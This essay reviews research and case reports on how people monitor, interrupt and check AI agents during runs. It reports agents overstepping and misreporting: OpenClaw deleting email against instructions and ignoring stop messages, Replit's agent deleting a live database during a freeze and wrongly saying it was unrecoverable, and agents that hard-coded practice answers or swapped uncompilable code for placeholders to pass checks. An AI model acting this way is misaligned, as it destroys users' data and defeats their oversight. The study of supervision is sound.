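Another problem with surveys about agents is that agents can fill them in. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded most of the others because they were completed too quickly, and five because the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. One answer they caught in manual review began, "A strong survey response would be:".

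A better method would be to interrupt people at random moments while an agent is running, ask what they are doing, and compare their answers with the product's records. This would catch the YouTube scrolling that people forget, though the question might remind them to check on the agent.

Of the 386 people in the table, 366 are software engineers or people recruited for their work with coding agents. The other 20 are eight designers and researchers in Pu and colleagues' study and the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed, whose examples of leaving an agent alone also came mostly from coding. Some of Pu and colleagues' participants used deep research tools, but Pu and colleagues treat deep research as a separate case, a long job that openly invites the user to leave. The interviews provide almost no direct evidence about someone who asks Gemini for a report and closes the laptop.

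## Experiments in which people watch an agent live

Experimenters, unlike interviewers, can choose tasks that contain a trap, so they know what people missed. Three teams have had people watch a working agent, or a recording of one, with some way to step in. Nearly everyone in such studies looks at the screen, so the results are mostly about the three steps to a cancellation that come after looking.

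### Supervising Operator on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a human supervisor can protect an agent from *dark patterns*, website designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services, each with one dark pattern. One site slipped an extra item into the cart at checkout. Another had a pre-ticked box consenting to share personal data for advertising.

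They first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. The best was Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in its own browser and later became part of ChatGPT agent. It avoided the dark pattern on 11 sites and paused to ask the user on the other five.

Twenty-two people then took part in hour-long video calls. Each did eight of the tasks alone, using invented personal details, and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them the study was about dark patterns.

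The supervisors watched a recording, so they avoided long waits and all saw the agent behave the same way. The screen showed Operator's plan as text beside its actions in the browser. Supervisors could pause the video, which stood in for the agent's requests for confirmation. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement with the agent. Skipping is the closest thing in the study to a cancellation, although no agent was running.

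### Better than working alone

In Tang and colleagues' results table, people supervising an agent avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it with or without the agent. Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided it 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for the dark pattern in 14 tasks, which doesn't match the ten in their table.

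The comparison is with people who did the tasks themselves. It shows that a person with Operator does better than a person without it, which could be because Operator is good at these tasks. Grouping the tasks by what Operator did when nobody was supervising it helps separate the two explanations:

| Tasks | Average avoidance, working alone | Average avoidance, supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks in which Operator had avoided the dark pattern unaided | 90% | 98% |
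| Two tasks with a misleading data-sharing checkbox, where Operator had paused to ask | 39% | 81% |
| Three tasks in which the safe choice was to give up, where Operator had also paused to ask | 28% | 36% |

If the recordings showed the same behaviour as the first tests, a supervisor who let every video play would have avoided all the dark patterns in the first row. Six of the ten improvements are in that row, so supervision may not have caused any of those six.

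At least one supervisor seems to have made things worse. The researchers' coding of the interviews includes someone who disagreed with the agent and misjudged the choice because of a popularity claim, such as how many people bought a product last month. Each condition had only about 11 people per task, so one person changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points. The two tasks in which supervisors did worse are therefore weak evidence.

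The checkbox tasks are the best evidence that supervision helped, but even in those tasks, supervisors may have been responding to a question from Operator rather than to something they noticed themselves.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three other prototypes that let people steer the agent and performed better than fully autonomous systems. But people who steer can supply a missing detail or finish a difficult step. The supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study could only approve or skip, which is closer to the choice between leaving a run alone and cancelling it.

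### How many stops were mistakes?

The last row of the table comes closest to a rate of well-founded cancellations. In one of its three tasks, a video site required users to register before commenting. In another, a notice above the subscribe button said that subscribing allowed the site to share personal information with its partners. In the third, a similar clause was deep inside a scrolling box of terms. Users could protect their data only by abandoning the task. Supervisors watching the agent abandoned it 25%, 50% and 33% of the time, so they let nearly two-thirds of these runs go ahead.

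In interviews after each task, supervisors who had fallen for a dark pattern most often said that earlier experience made the request seem normal (four coded comments) or that the agent had done what they would have done themselves (also four). Three comments were about details they had missed in the reduced view, and two came from people who had focused on the agent's text instead of the website. The comments suggest that the display contributed to these failures, but that supervisors more often saw what was happening and didn't regard it as a fault.

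Some of them may have been right, by their own standards, to let the run continue. In six coded comments, people working alone expressed no concern about disclosing personal data. For someone who feels that way, a run that subscribes and shares their data still produces a usable result, so cancelling it would be a mistake.

Tang and colleagues attribute the overall gain to caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as moving on without scrolling to the end of the terms and conditions. By doing so, they avoided dark patterns they had not identified.

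The researchers counted abandoning a task as a successful way to avoid manipulation, so someone who stopped every shopping task would have had a very high avoidance rate without buying anything. The avoidance rate is therefore a poor guide to how well people chose which runs to stop.

Some of the stops were probably mistakes, because in the 11 tasks that Operator could handle by itself, ending the run did not protect anyone from the dark pattern. The supervisor might still have had a good reason to stop the agent, for example if it was about to buy the wrong bin bags. Nine coded comments from successful trials came from people who disagreed with the agent's choice and wanted it corrected.

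The paper doesn't report how many runs participants skipped, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it. The researchers could probably get the count from their annotated session transcripts. Even with that count, the study would lack a comparison with ordinary websites, because every site in it contained a dark pattern.

In the earlier example of an hour-long run, if looking at minute 15 led the user to cancel 36% of failing runs, it would save run time on average only if it also led them to cancel fewer than about 27% of good ones. A user who cancels at the first surprise could easily cancel more than that.

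Run time is the wrong measure for these tasks, though, because a user might reasonably accept several wasted runs to prevent one irreversible disclosure of personal data. A user waiting for a research report has much less reason to stop the agent at the first odd step, because a bad report does little harm until someone relies on it.

### Watching the plan and the browser at once

Most supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study switched between the text and the browser, and some read only the text. Eight said they often missed actions while switching because the screen changed so quickly. They had this trouble even though they could pause the video.

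Operator's text was not a substitute for watching the browser. It described what Operator was doing but not why, and 13 participants said they had to infer the reasons. One participant saw Operator choose a product and assumed the product was the cheapest.

Other agents in the study gave reasons, some of which could have helped a supervisor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that the data-sharing box was already ticked and concluded that it had nothing to do there. On the site that added an extra item to the cart, it noticed the duplicate and checked out anyway. Anyone reading the log at those moments had a fair chance of catching the mistake. But no agent explicitly recognised the dark pattern in more than six of the 16 tasks, so the log would usually have contained no hint of trouble and the user would have had to study the page.

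Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent was acting on. Four said they paid attention only to the item the agent had selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. After the agent clicked on a product, one participant said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and noticed that they might be too small.

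A live view shows only what the agent looks at, so it is a poor way to notice what the agent has left out. When an agent is shopping, for example, a better product further down the page may never appear on the screen. Similarly, a deep research tool may never open an important source. A user who knows the subject might notice that the source is missing from the log, but watching more closely won't help a user who doesn't.

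Participants said they had seen no deceptive design after 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did alone. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence of narrowed attention. The difference is small, and some of it may arise because supervisors have less reason to notice a trap that Operator has already avoided.

The researchers propose replacing the two panels with marks on the web page, showing which sections the agent has read, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. This would reduce the switching and make unread sections stand out. They didn't test the idea, and the marks could make a page look safe when the agent had overlooked a problem.

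### Beginners with Operator and Manus

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) observed 31 people who had never used an AI agent before as they used Operator or Manus live. Each participant attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants had 20 minutes for each task and thought aloud on a video call while an interviewer watched. They made 33 attempts with Manus and 29 with Operator.

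Manus showed users a detailed log of its actions in the conversation. Beside the conversation, it displayed a live view of its computer, a control for replaying earlier steps and a checklist of progress. Participants repeatedly complained that the log was too long and appeared too fast to follow.

Several participants ignored pages of intermediate output and cared only about the result. Others liked to follow the agent's progress but struggled to find the important steps among paragraphs that all looked the same. A third group found the output exhausting, and one of them said, "It's just non-stop spewing."

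Even people who read the log could not always understand it. One participant saw entries such as "clicking element" and couldn't tell whether they were ordinary jargon or a sign that something had gone wrong. Such a user might cancel a good run because of a normal entry or ignore one that signals a real problem.

People can like a display without understanding it. One participant found it "just amazing" to watch the agent's mind working, much as Buell and Norton's participants valued a travel site more when they could see it searching. Making slides with Manus received the highest usability score of any combination of task and product (90.6 out of 100), despite the complaints about its log. A company that tests its activity log by asking customers whether they are satisfied could therefore miss that they can't use the log to supervise the agent.

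Operator had a simpler display, but it hid failures. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error. Many who encountered one while Operator was using its browser didn't realise that anything had failed. Operator usually froze without an error message, and participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own instructions. They often reworded the prompt several times before the interviewer stepped in, and a beginner at home could go on for much longer.

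One participant did recognise that Operator was stuck. It lacked access to something it needed and "just was kind of circling", and the participant later regretted not having done more to help it. The participant recognised the fault but did not act in time, much as in three of Zhou and colleagues' trials.

Participants also had trouble with the controls. One wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. The products either made these controls hard to find or did not offer them in a form that beginners recognised.

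Manus accepted new instructions while working and told users so. Some participants missed the message, and others worried that writing to the agent would derail it or lose its progress. That worry would discourage people from correcting a bad run, although it would also protect good runs from needless interference. If the agent does keep its work when it receives a message, a note saying so beside the text box might help.

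Shome and colleagues did not count how often people tried to stop a run. They also chose tasks they knew the agents could do, so participants rarely had a reason to cancel. The study helps explain why someone watching an agent may still do nothing, but it can't show how common this is.

### Approving a plan or catching a mistake

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct comparison of supervision methods. Forty-eight participants used agents on the live web under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved.

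The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they could correct one once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening during the run did not improve as much.

This supports the approach of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, who put their effort into the plan and seldom watched the agent carry it out. It also weakens the case for watching the agent after the planning is done, because checking on a run saves less when fewer runs fail.

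The weaker gain in intervention is harder to interpret, because a plan may prevent the faults that are easiest to catch. In an invented example, 20 of 100 runs go wrong, ten in obvious ways and ten in subtle ways. A supervisor who stops 80% of the obvious failures and 20% of the subtle ones stops half of all failing runs. If a better plan prevents eight of the obvious failures, an equally skilled supervisor will stop only 30% of the 12 that remain. An experiment would need to plant identical faults under each strategy to show whether people had become better or worse at catching them.

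Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that whether participants intervened depended on both the controls they had and whether they could tell, during the run, that a risky moment required their judgement. Similarly, the supervisors in Tang and colleagues' study mostly accepted what the agent did, but when it explicitly asked them to confirm an action, such as placing an order, they almost always examined it first.

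So a well-timed question may do more than a continuous live view, but it is hard to decide when the agent should ask. Operator's safety policy made it pause before certain kinds of action, such as financial transactions, which a company can list in advance. It is much harder to write a rule that makes an agent pause when it has misunderstood a request or picked a poor source, because the agent or a separate monitor would first have to detect a possible mistake.

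### From a paid session to an ordinary afternoon

In the studies by Tang, Shome and their colleagues, participants were paid $25 to spend about an hour with a researcher and had no other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator study showed that these are good conditions for watching a machine.

Ordinary users are often busy. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants said Operator's slowness would matter less if the agent could run in the background while they did something else. Four of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed gave each agent its own full screen, so they had to leave one to check another. Developers across the whole interview group often missed updates when they looked away, even briefly.

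People who watch an agent only some of the time could stop far fewer unsafe tasks than people in these experiments. In Tang and colleagues' study, supervisors abandoned 36% of the tasks in which abandoning was the only safe choice. If a user at home watched during 30% of such runs (a hypothetical figure) and did equally well when watching, they would stop only 11%. The share would be lower still if they sometimes looked at the wrong time, since a registration form or a consent notice may be on the screen for only a few seconds.

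Ordinary users could also be better supervisors than the people in these experiments for other reasons. In Tang and colleagues' study, the personal details belonged to an invented John Doe, and nobody was spending their own money. One participant said he wouldn't want an agent to do his shopping, because the money would be his. People would probably watch a real purchase more closely, at least the first few times. Regular users would also learn what a normal log looks like, which Shome and colleagues' beginners had no chance to do.

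Neither study can show how people behave late in a long run. Tang and colleagues fitted 16 tasks, with a questionnaire and an interview after each, into about an hour, so each recording can have lasted only a few minutes. Shome and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes per task and spent much of it writing prompts and reading results. Neither team reported how long people took to stop a run after a fault appeared, so it is impossible to estimate how much of a run their supervision would have saved.

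Tang and colleagues also gave every supervisor the same split screen, so they could not measure the effect of the live view. A better test would give half of the participants a live view and the other half only a spinner and a stop button, with the same mixture of good and failing runs. Both groups would need other paid work while the agent ran, and the researchers would have to let every stopped run continue, without showing it to participants, to find out how it would have ended.

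## Experiments on finding faults in agent logs

A user who opens the log in time still has to work out whether the run is failing. Experiments on this skill mostly use finished runs, so the researchers know which ones failed and can show every participant the same record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype for browsing the web under human supervision. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

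### Coming back to a long log

Only the first study used live runs. Participants ran three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The screen showed the agent's plan, a text entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and a live view of the browser. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser, or try again.

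Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and review the work later. But nine found the text, screenshots or plans too wordy or repetitive. One said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back."

Among the attempts that ran to completion, one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts went wrong. These results are for the person and agent together, so they overstate how often people missed a fault. In six aquarium attempts, for example, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed but still didn't get the right answer.

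The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has a separate price for residents. Two participants caught this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Both requested the resident price, and the agent failed to provide it. They might have done better to cancel the agent and look up the price themselves.

In the one failed pizza order, the log incorrectly listed three items as added to the cart. The browser showed only two, but the participant believed the log. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway and didn't act.

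### Shorter summaries of the same run

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was right, wrong or impossible to confirm. They could still open the full trace. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions as a sequence of boxes.
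- **Citation:** a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

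For some questions, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. Each kind of summary had its own three questions, so the specification may have done best partly because its questions were easier to check.

The percentages correspond to 36 of 69 wrong answers recognised and 3 of 36 right answers rejected. That is a hit rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 8%, close to the 50% and 10% in the earlier example of an hour-long run. But the look in that example took two minutes, and these reviews took about seven. If a seven-minute look at minute 15 were this accurate, a run-minute would have to be worth about two attention-minutes for the look to pay, compared with 0.6 in the example. (The review times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, so ordinary users might be faster.)

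Participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least on average. But when the researchers asked eight of them about checking, those eight ranked it first for that purpose because it was detailed.

### A reasonable process with a wrong result

Six participants in the summary study accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart, which emphasized process the most, had the lowest detection rate.

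A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that a run succeeded, because many failing runs have one too. Suppose that 20% of runs fail, and that the process looks reasonable in 90% of good runs and 80% of failing ones. Seeing a reasonable process should then lower a user's estimate of the chance of failure only from 20% to 18%. If just 30% of failing runs looked reasonable, it should lower the estimate to 8%. Participants seem to have treated a reasonable process as strong evidence of success even though it was weak.

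An agent can choose the right website, open the right page and copy the price from the wrong row. A summary would show the first two steps but not the mistake in the third. Four participants also accepted wrong answers partly because they could see evidence, though they had not confirmed that it supported the answer.

Reading the process did help people find steps the agent had skipped. One question was which hikes in Yellowstone at least three people with kids had recommended. A participant correctly rejected the agent's answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But reading the process is much less useful for telling whether the agent did each step correctly.

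A user deciding whether to cancel an agent 15 minutes into a run can often see only its process. In the first study, four of the 12 participants concentrated on the final result, and another four investigated only if something in the output looked wrong. These eight relied on a cue that may not exist while the agent is still working, which is a particular problem for cancelling.

### Faster checks, more confidence and the same number of errors found

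The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

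| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy across all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and reduced slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. The new interface saved 41 seconds on correct rejections, and the times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the time saved by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

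The confidence interval for time runs from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower with the new interface, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain. The study therefore found no clear improvement in accuracy, but the interface could still affect it in either direction.

Of the three results, only the increase in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. This result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface. The calculation treats these as independent even though one person could contribute two of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The researchers also compared several subsets of the answers, which makes a result like this more likely to appear by chance.

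The averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy differed only because participants rejected two of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. If the same thing happened during a run, the new interface would slightly reduce mistaken cancellations without increasing justified ones.

The confidence ratings also suggest that low confidence was no longer a useful warning with the new interface. With the ordinary trace, participants' average confidence was 5.05 after accepting a right answer and 3.64 after accepting a wrong one, so a user who felt unsure had good reason to keep checking. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so participants were no less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones.

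The green check marks beside the requirements may be responsible. The researchers based them on the trace, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Nine participants also checked parts of the task where mistakes would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and often missed errors elsewhere.

### Silent defects and failed checks

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether people find a fault when nothing on the screen points to it. Thirty-six participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a *silent defect*, which the automated checks missed. In the other two, it had a *visible failure*, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem.

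Participants reviewed the code after the agent had written it. They could read it, test it with their own inputs or question the agent. The researchers told them that the automated checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). One defect made a billing function ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed that defect, but one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes.

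Participants' confidence averaged 4.50 out of 5 on the billing task and 4.08 on the scheduling task, a small difference given how much harder the scheduling defect was to catch. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) with an unresolved silent defect.

The paper reports no comparable detection rate or confidence rating for visible failures. Participants had to make the checks pass before they could hand over the code, so they could hardly miss that something was wrong. This design almost guaranteed the researchers' observation that people readily identified visible failures. A better comparison would let participants submit code that failed the checks, just as a user can accept a poor report.

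The results for silent defects also show where people got stuck. The stages roughly match the four steps to a cancellation, although the last one here was fixing the code:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | – |
| Participant checked beyond the automated checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checking produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 54% |
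| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by a different route. On the first route, by far the most defects were lost between checking and producing evidence of the defect. If everyone had checked and the success rates of later steps had stayed the same, participants would have fixed 40% of defects by that route instead of 37%. If every check had produced evidence, they would have fixed 68%. A notification that only persuades people to check would therefore have made little difference in this experiment.

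Programming skill mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

A visible failure may also make people check the next piece of work more carefully, but a single good run could be enough to make them careless again. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only one of 11. The latter group had only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

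### What the gaze recordings measured

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes. This could have provided a rare direct measure of whether people watch an agent while it works, but the researchers averaged eye movements over whole tasks, which included reading the instructions, waiting, editing and testing.

The researchers measured how participants moved their eyes, as well as how long they looked at the agent's part of the screen. Even the eye-movement measures were unreliable. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per minute when they resolved the defect. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another had more fixations per minute when they resolved the defect.

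Somebody could still answer the question from the recordings, because the researchers synchronised the gaze data with their log of prompts and responses. They could pick out the seconds when the agent was working and count how many each participant spent watching. The waits were probably short, though, since each task involved writing one function.

Keyboard records were more informative. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8). A product that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could therefore classify its most careful users as absent.

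### Reading a log faster

Other researchers have made logs much quicker to use. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that separates an agent's activity, timeline, files and terminal output. Eight participants each answered questions about two finished runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard. The runs had lasted 19 to 40 minutes, and each came with 14 or 15 questions, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time.

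Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, a 38% reduction (p = 0.023). Zhao and colleagues calculated the p-value by swapping the two interface labels within the eight participants' results in all 256 possible ways. Only six of these gave an average difference at least as large as the real one. This is decent evidence of a difference for these people and questions, but eight participants are too few to estimate its size precisely. Accuracy was also higher with AgentGUI, at 93% compared with 80% for the dashboard (p = 0.031), partly because one participant scored only 50% with the dashboard.

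*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's steps as a branching diagram. Twenty participants answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded excerpts. They were right 95% of the time with the diagram and 76% with the ordinary log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

These results look much better than Magentic-UI's, probably because the participants had an easier job. Someone who has to answer a question about a log knows what to look for, and Zhao and colleagues also told their participants where to find the relevant information. A user checking on an agent has to work out whether anything has gone wrong.

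People who read a trace quickly can still misjudge whether to cancel a run, as two runs in the AgentGUI study illustrate. In both, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. In one run, it wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions, and scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the test. In the other, the agent started doing the same thing, then changed course and rewrote the prompt, scoring 45% on the test.

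A user who spotted the written-in answers and cancelled both runs would have stopped one that broke its instructions and one that was about to correct itself. A clearer log would let the user make both decisions sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily help them tell the runs apart. No participants in either study were asked whether they would stop a run.

In a harder test, *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) gave students and doctoral candidates in computer science 12 minutes to find the software bug that had caused a finished run to fail. They succeeded in two of 12 attempts with raw logs and six of 10 with a debugger designed for agents. Users don't need to find the bug to cancel a run, so these results probably understate how well people could recognise that a run was failing. But the participants already knew that the runs had failed.

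Some studies of log displays don't measure whether people correctly identify faults. *XAgen* (2025) reports that participants rated its display higher than terminal logs for understanding and satisfaction. *DiLLS* (2026) had people diagnose failures but found it difficult to establish which diagnoses were correct.

### Which faults show up in time

Some faults become visible only long after they occur. *CUADebug* (2026) distinguishes the earliest mistake that caused a failure from the final symptom. Suppose the agent makes that mistake at minute 5 of an hour-long run, but the first visible sign comes at minute 40. Even someone who watches continuously can save only 20 of the 55 minutes after the mistake by canceling the run.

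The examples in these experiments suggest the following division:

| Fault | What the display shows during the run | Can a user catch it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | The same action several times | Usually, once there are too many repeats to be normal retries |
| Stall | No new activity | Sometimes, but a slow step looks the same |
| Wrong site, folder or file | Its name or address | Yes, if the user knows the right one |
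| Error message or failed check | An explicit warning | Yes, but the agent may recover |
| Guess or hidden assumption | Perhaps one line among many | Only with close reading |
| Missing step or source | Nothing | Only if the user thinks of what is missing |
| False report of success | A success message | Only by checking the actual file, cart or website |
| Subtle error in the work | Ordinary progress | Rarely, without testing the work |

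A progress display is probably most useful when an agent is stuck in a loop. In one of the runs Hutter and Pradel used, a coding agent repeated the same edit until the run ended. A user could notice this without understanding the code, and nearly everything the agent did after the first few repeats was wasted.

Error messages are more ambiguous. One of Yan and colleagues' participants had an agent compare two interface techniques and found three errors in the finished trace. One was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files, so it couldn't produce the web page the participant wanted. Someone who cancelled because of the search error would have stopped a run that was going to fail for a different reason. In another run, the same message could easily lead someone to cancel an agent that would have succeeded.

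The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed made the related complaint that logs show isolated symptoms, such as a failed command, without the cause. They also distrusted logs in which the agent claims, without evidence, to have done something.

Better displays could make some hidden faults visible. In another of Hutter and Pradel's runs, a tool reported success although the agent's change had never reached the code. Participants with raw logs mostly missed this. The debugger displayed the actual code changes, so its users could see that one was missing. A shopping agent could show the cart's contents beside its claim to have added three items. Magentic-UI's lists of assumptions might expose a guessed ticket price, though the researchers tested them only after runs had finished.

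Omissions, such as a source that a deep research tool never opens, are harder to display. In the third Magentic-UI study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

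## Case reports: runs stopped late, stopped in time or left alone

Participants in those experiments lost nothing if they missed a fault. Case reports come from people who used agents on their own email, databases and code, and some of them had to stop a run in a hurry.

### Messages that failed to stop an email agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent's software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting email.

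The display showed each command in the chat as the agent ran it, some with a comment in plain English. One comment described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Anyone who had asked for suggestions could see from that comment that the agent was doing the wrong thing.

Yue reacted within minutes. She asked what the agent was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept issuing commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the computer. So the agent was still working roughly two minutes after her first order and may have continued for much longer.

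Another user claimed that sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the run, though someone with several tasks queued would have to repeat it. Yue's messages all contained more than that word. If the claim is right, OpenClaw treated "stop" as a control and "Stop don't do anything" as one more message. Few people would remember that distinction while their email was disappearing, and a stop button would avoid the problem. A maker could also test its stop control before anyone needs it, by pressing stop at random moments and counting how many more actions the agent takes.

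PC Gamer, which reports the claim, also questions whether the story is real, since a bare "stop" seems the obvious thing to try. That is a weak reason for doubt, because people in a panic often type the first thing that comes to mind. A safety director would also have had little reason to invent what she called a "rookie mistake". Still, the timeline depends on her own screenshots.

Yue said she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Unlike the busy people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator, she was still watching the agent, so her overconfidence probably had its effect earlier, when she gave it her real inbox.

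### A deletion that the user found afterwards

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the AI agent from Replit, an online programming platform. Although he had ordered a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

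In a July 18 post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin says the deletion happened at the end of the previous working day. A press report reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he returned to the project to find the data gone. He therefore probably discovered the deletion within a day, but he apparently wasn't there to read the activity log when it happened.

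Looking more often might not have helped. A single command can delete a database in seconds, so a user who checks every 15 minutes will almost always look before anything is wrong or after the data is gone. The earlier calculation for an hour-long run doesn't apply to a run that does nearly all its damage at once. A permission request before the command, or a technical block on it, would protect the user much better than a live view.

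Lemkin then questioned the agent, which confirmed that it had run commands without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't undo the deletion, and he seemed to believe this at first. He eventually tried a rollback and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, so he could have found this option sooner.

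### Faults caught during an 11-day project

The best account of a user catching faults in time comes from Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, and used Claude Code to translate its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language to another. He ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 agents working at a time. For most of those days, he read their outputs and had Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. (Anthropic had bought Bun, so Sumner was describing his employer's product.)

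Sumner tried the process on three files before starting it on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, several agents began using commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes, which interfered with other agents' work because they all shared one copy of the code. Sumner redirected the run rather than cancelling it. He had Claude rewrite the workflow's instructions to forbid those commands, and the work resumed.

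Sumner doesn't say exactly when he noticed the fault, but he seems to have done so soon after it began. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts this stage of the project at about two days. Even if he took ten minutes to notice, less than 0.4% of the stage had passed, so he had almost no work to lose by interrupting.

Another fault was harder to see. Sumner wanted the translated code to *compile*, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program. The agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with placeholders. Each placeholder removed an error, so anyone watching the error count would have seen steady progress. The agents' suspiciously long comments justifying their workarounds revealed the problem. Sumner told the agents that reviewed the code to reject such workarounds, and the behaviour stopped a few hours later.

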